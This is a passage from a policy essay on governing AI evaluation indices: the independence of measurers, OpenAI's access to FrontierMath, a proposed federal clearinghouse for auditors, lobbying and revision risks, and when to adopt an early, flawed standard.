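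### Separate the people who measure from those with a stake

Coyle writes that ministers controlled Britain's claimant count in the 1980s, and that the resulting disputes helped make the country's statistical office independent. An AI index has the same weakness if the companies it grades choose the tests, or if an official who has promised that AI is safe can change the method.

FrontierMath is a weaker example to follow here. OpenAI paid for it and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, has exclusive access to most of the problems and many of the solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know the details of this arrangement, and that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its role. Epoch AI withholds some problems and solutions from OpenAI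 as a check. On the hardest tier, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of the others, so there was no sign that access had helped. On the easier tiers, it did slightly better on problems where OpenAI had the solutions. Both comparisons involve too few problems to establish whether access helped.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to stand between AI companies and their auditors. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that chose to join, and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies now do their own evaluations or choose who does them, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

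Assigning auditors is the most valuable part of the proposal because it removes that reason while companies still pay. The proposal's main weakness is that the fee is voluntary, so the companies that most need an audit could stay out. A government could make membership a condition of selling to federal agencies, or insurers could require it. Accreditation could also cause lock-in. If the minimum standards name particular tests, auditors will train staff and build software around those tests, and then have a reason to defend them.

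The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and that private auditors under federal oversight can fill the gap. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body under the same pressures, and a president might dismiss its head, as happened at the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025. It would help to give the clearinghouse's leaders fixed terms, if courts allowed them, and to require it to publish the methods and results of audits. It would also help to leave private indices free to compete with it, so that users could compare results.

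### Objections

None of this will stop people from quoting a single number. The 2009 commission's dashboard did not displace GDP, and most reports on American unemployment still lead with U-3. If the makers of an AI index refuse to choose a headline figure, a journalist or a company will probably average the scores for them. The makers would do better to choose one themselves and publish the other scores beside it. Even if the public ignores the other scores, lawmakers and insurers can write them into laws and contracts.

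If an agency has the power to update the index, companies can lobby it to do so in their favor. Technology companies already complain that the national accounts understate their importance, and Coyle suggests, from the finance industry's experience, that such pressure can work. AI companies have a lot of money at stake and hold much of the data a regulator needs. But companies can also lobby over a number fixed in law, first when legislators write the law and later to stop them from changing it. The agency should publish what companies tell it. It should also use the same procedure to tighten a rule as to loosen it, to avoid the one-sided protection that British law gave the RPI. These safeguards would not stop a government determined to weaken the index, whereas a number fixed in law might, at least until the legislature changed it.

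Frequent revision can make deterioration hard to see, as it did when Britain changed its unemployment count about thirty times. Index makers can limit this by grouping small changes on set dates, keeping a few tests unchanged, and publishing the old score once more beside the new one. The unchanged tests will gradually leak into training data, so they can be used to check the new version but not as a permanent standard.

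Zhu gives an example of a revision that readers can check. The study first estimated the yearly price decline at about 52%, then revised it to 40%. Zhu had taken prices for the last month, August 2026, from live websites and all earlier prices from archived pages, and the index fell in August mainly because the source had changed. The revision dropped August, which meant overriding a rule that Zhu had set before seeing the result. Such a choice can hide manipulation, but Zhu reports the rule, the reason for overriding it and the result with August included, so readers can use the first figure if they prefer.

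### When an early standard is worth the risk

A flawed standard may be better than none. The first monthly unemployment survey had faults, but before it nobody knew how many Americans were out of work at a given moment. If legislators wait for a fully valid measure of AI risk, they may have nothing in place when a serious accident happens.

The answer depends largely on how long the flaws would last. Suppose a good standard would prevent 10 units of harm a year but takes two years to develop, while a flawed one is ready now and would prevent 6. Adopting the flawed one gains

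2 years × 6 = 12

If it then stays in place after the good one is ready, it loses

10 − 6 = 4 units a year

Three years of lock-in cancel out the early gain. If the flawed standard lasts ten years too long, people end up 28 units worse off than if legislators had waited. Real legislators won't know these numbers, but they can influence how long the flawed standard lasts by setting review dates and a way to replace it.

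Setting a standard early makes more sense when waiting is dangerous, when using the standard will reveal its mistakes, and when few other rules depend on it. Who adopts it first also matters. Coyle describes a network model in which a new standard can spread to almost everyone once a few well-connected members switch. If the largest insurers and regulators adopt a poor first version, smaller ones will probably follow before anyone has tested it.

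| Possible standard | Adopt it now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A common form for reporting AI incidents | Yes | It produces evidence, and researchers can reclassify old reports later |
| Training compute as a first filter | Yes, if an agency can change the threshold | Crossing it leads mainly to closer examination |
| A hacking score that triggers an audit | Yes, with frequent reviews and an overlap for each new version | The test is close to the danger, but could saturate within months |
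| One overall grade that decides whether a company may release a model | No | Nobody has shown that such grades predict harm |

California's SB 53 mostly follows this order. Singer and colleagues describe it as a way to produce evidence about risks for later policies, with government bodies checking companies' claims. Anthropic's draft federal bill would attach a heavier consequence by letting the government block a release. That power may well be justified before anyone can measure catastrophic risk accurately. In that case, the law should let officials act on several kinds of evidence and require them to publish their reasons, so that the decision doesn't rest on a single early number.
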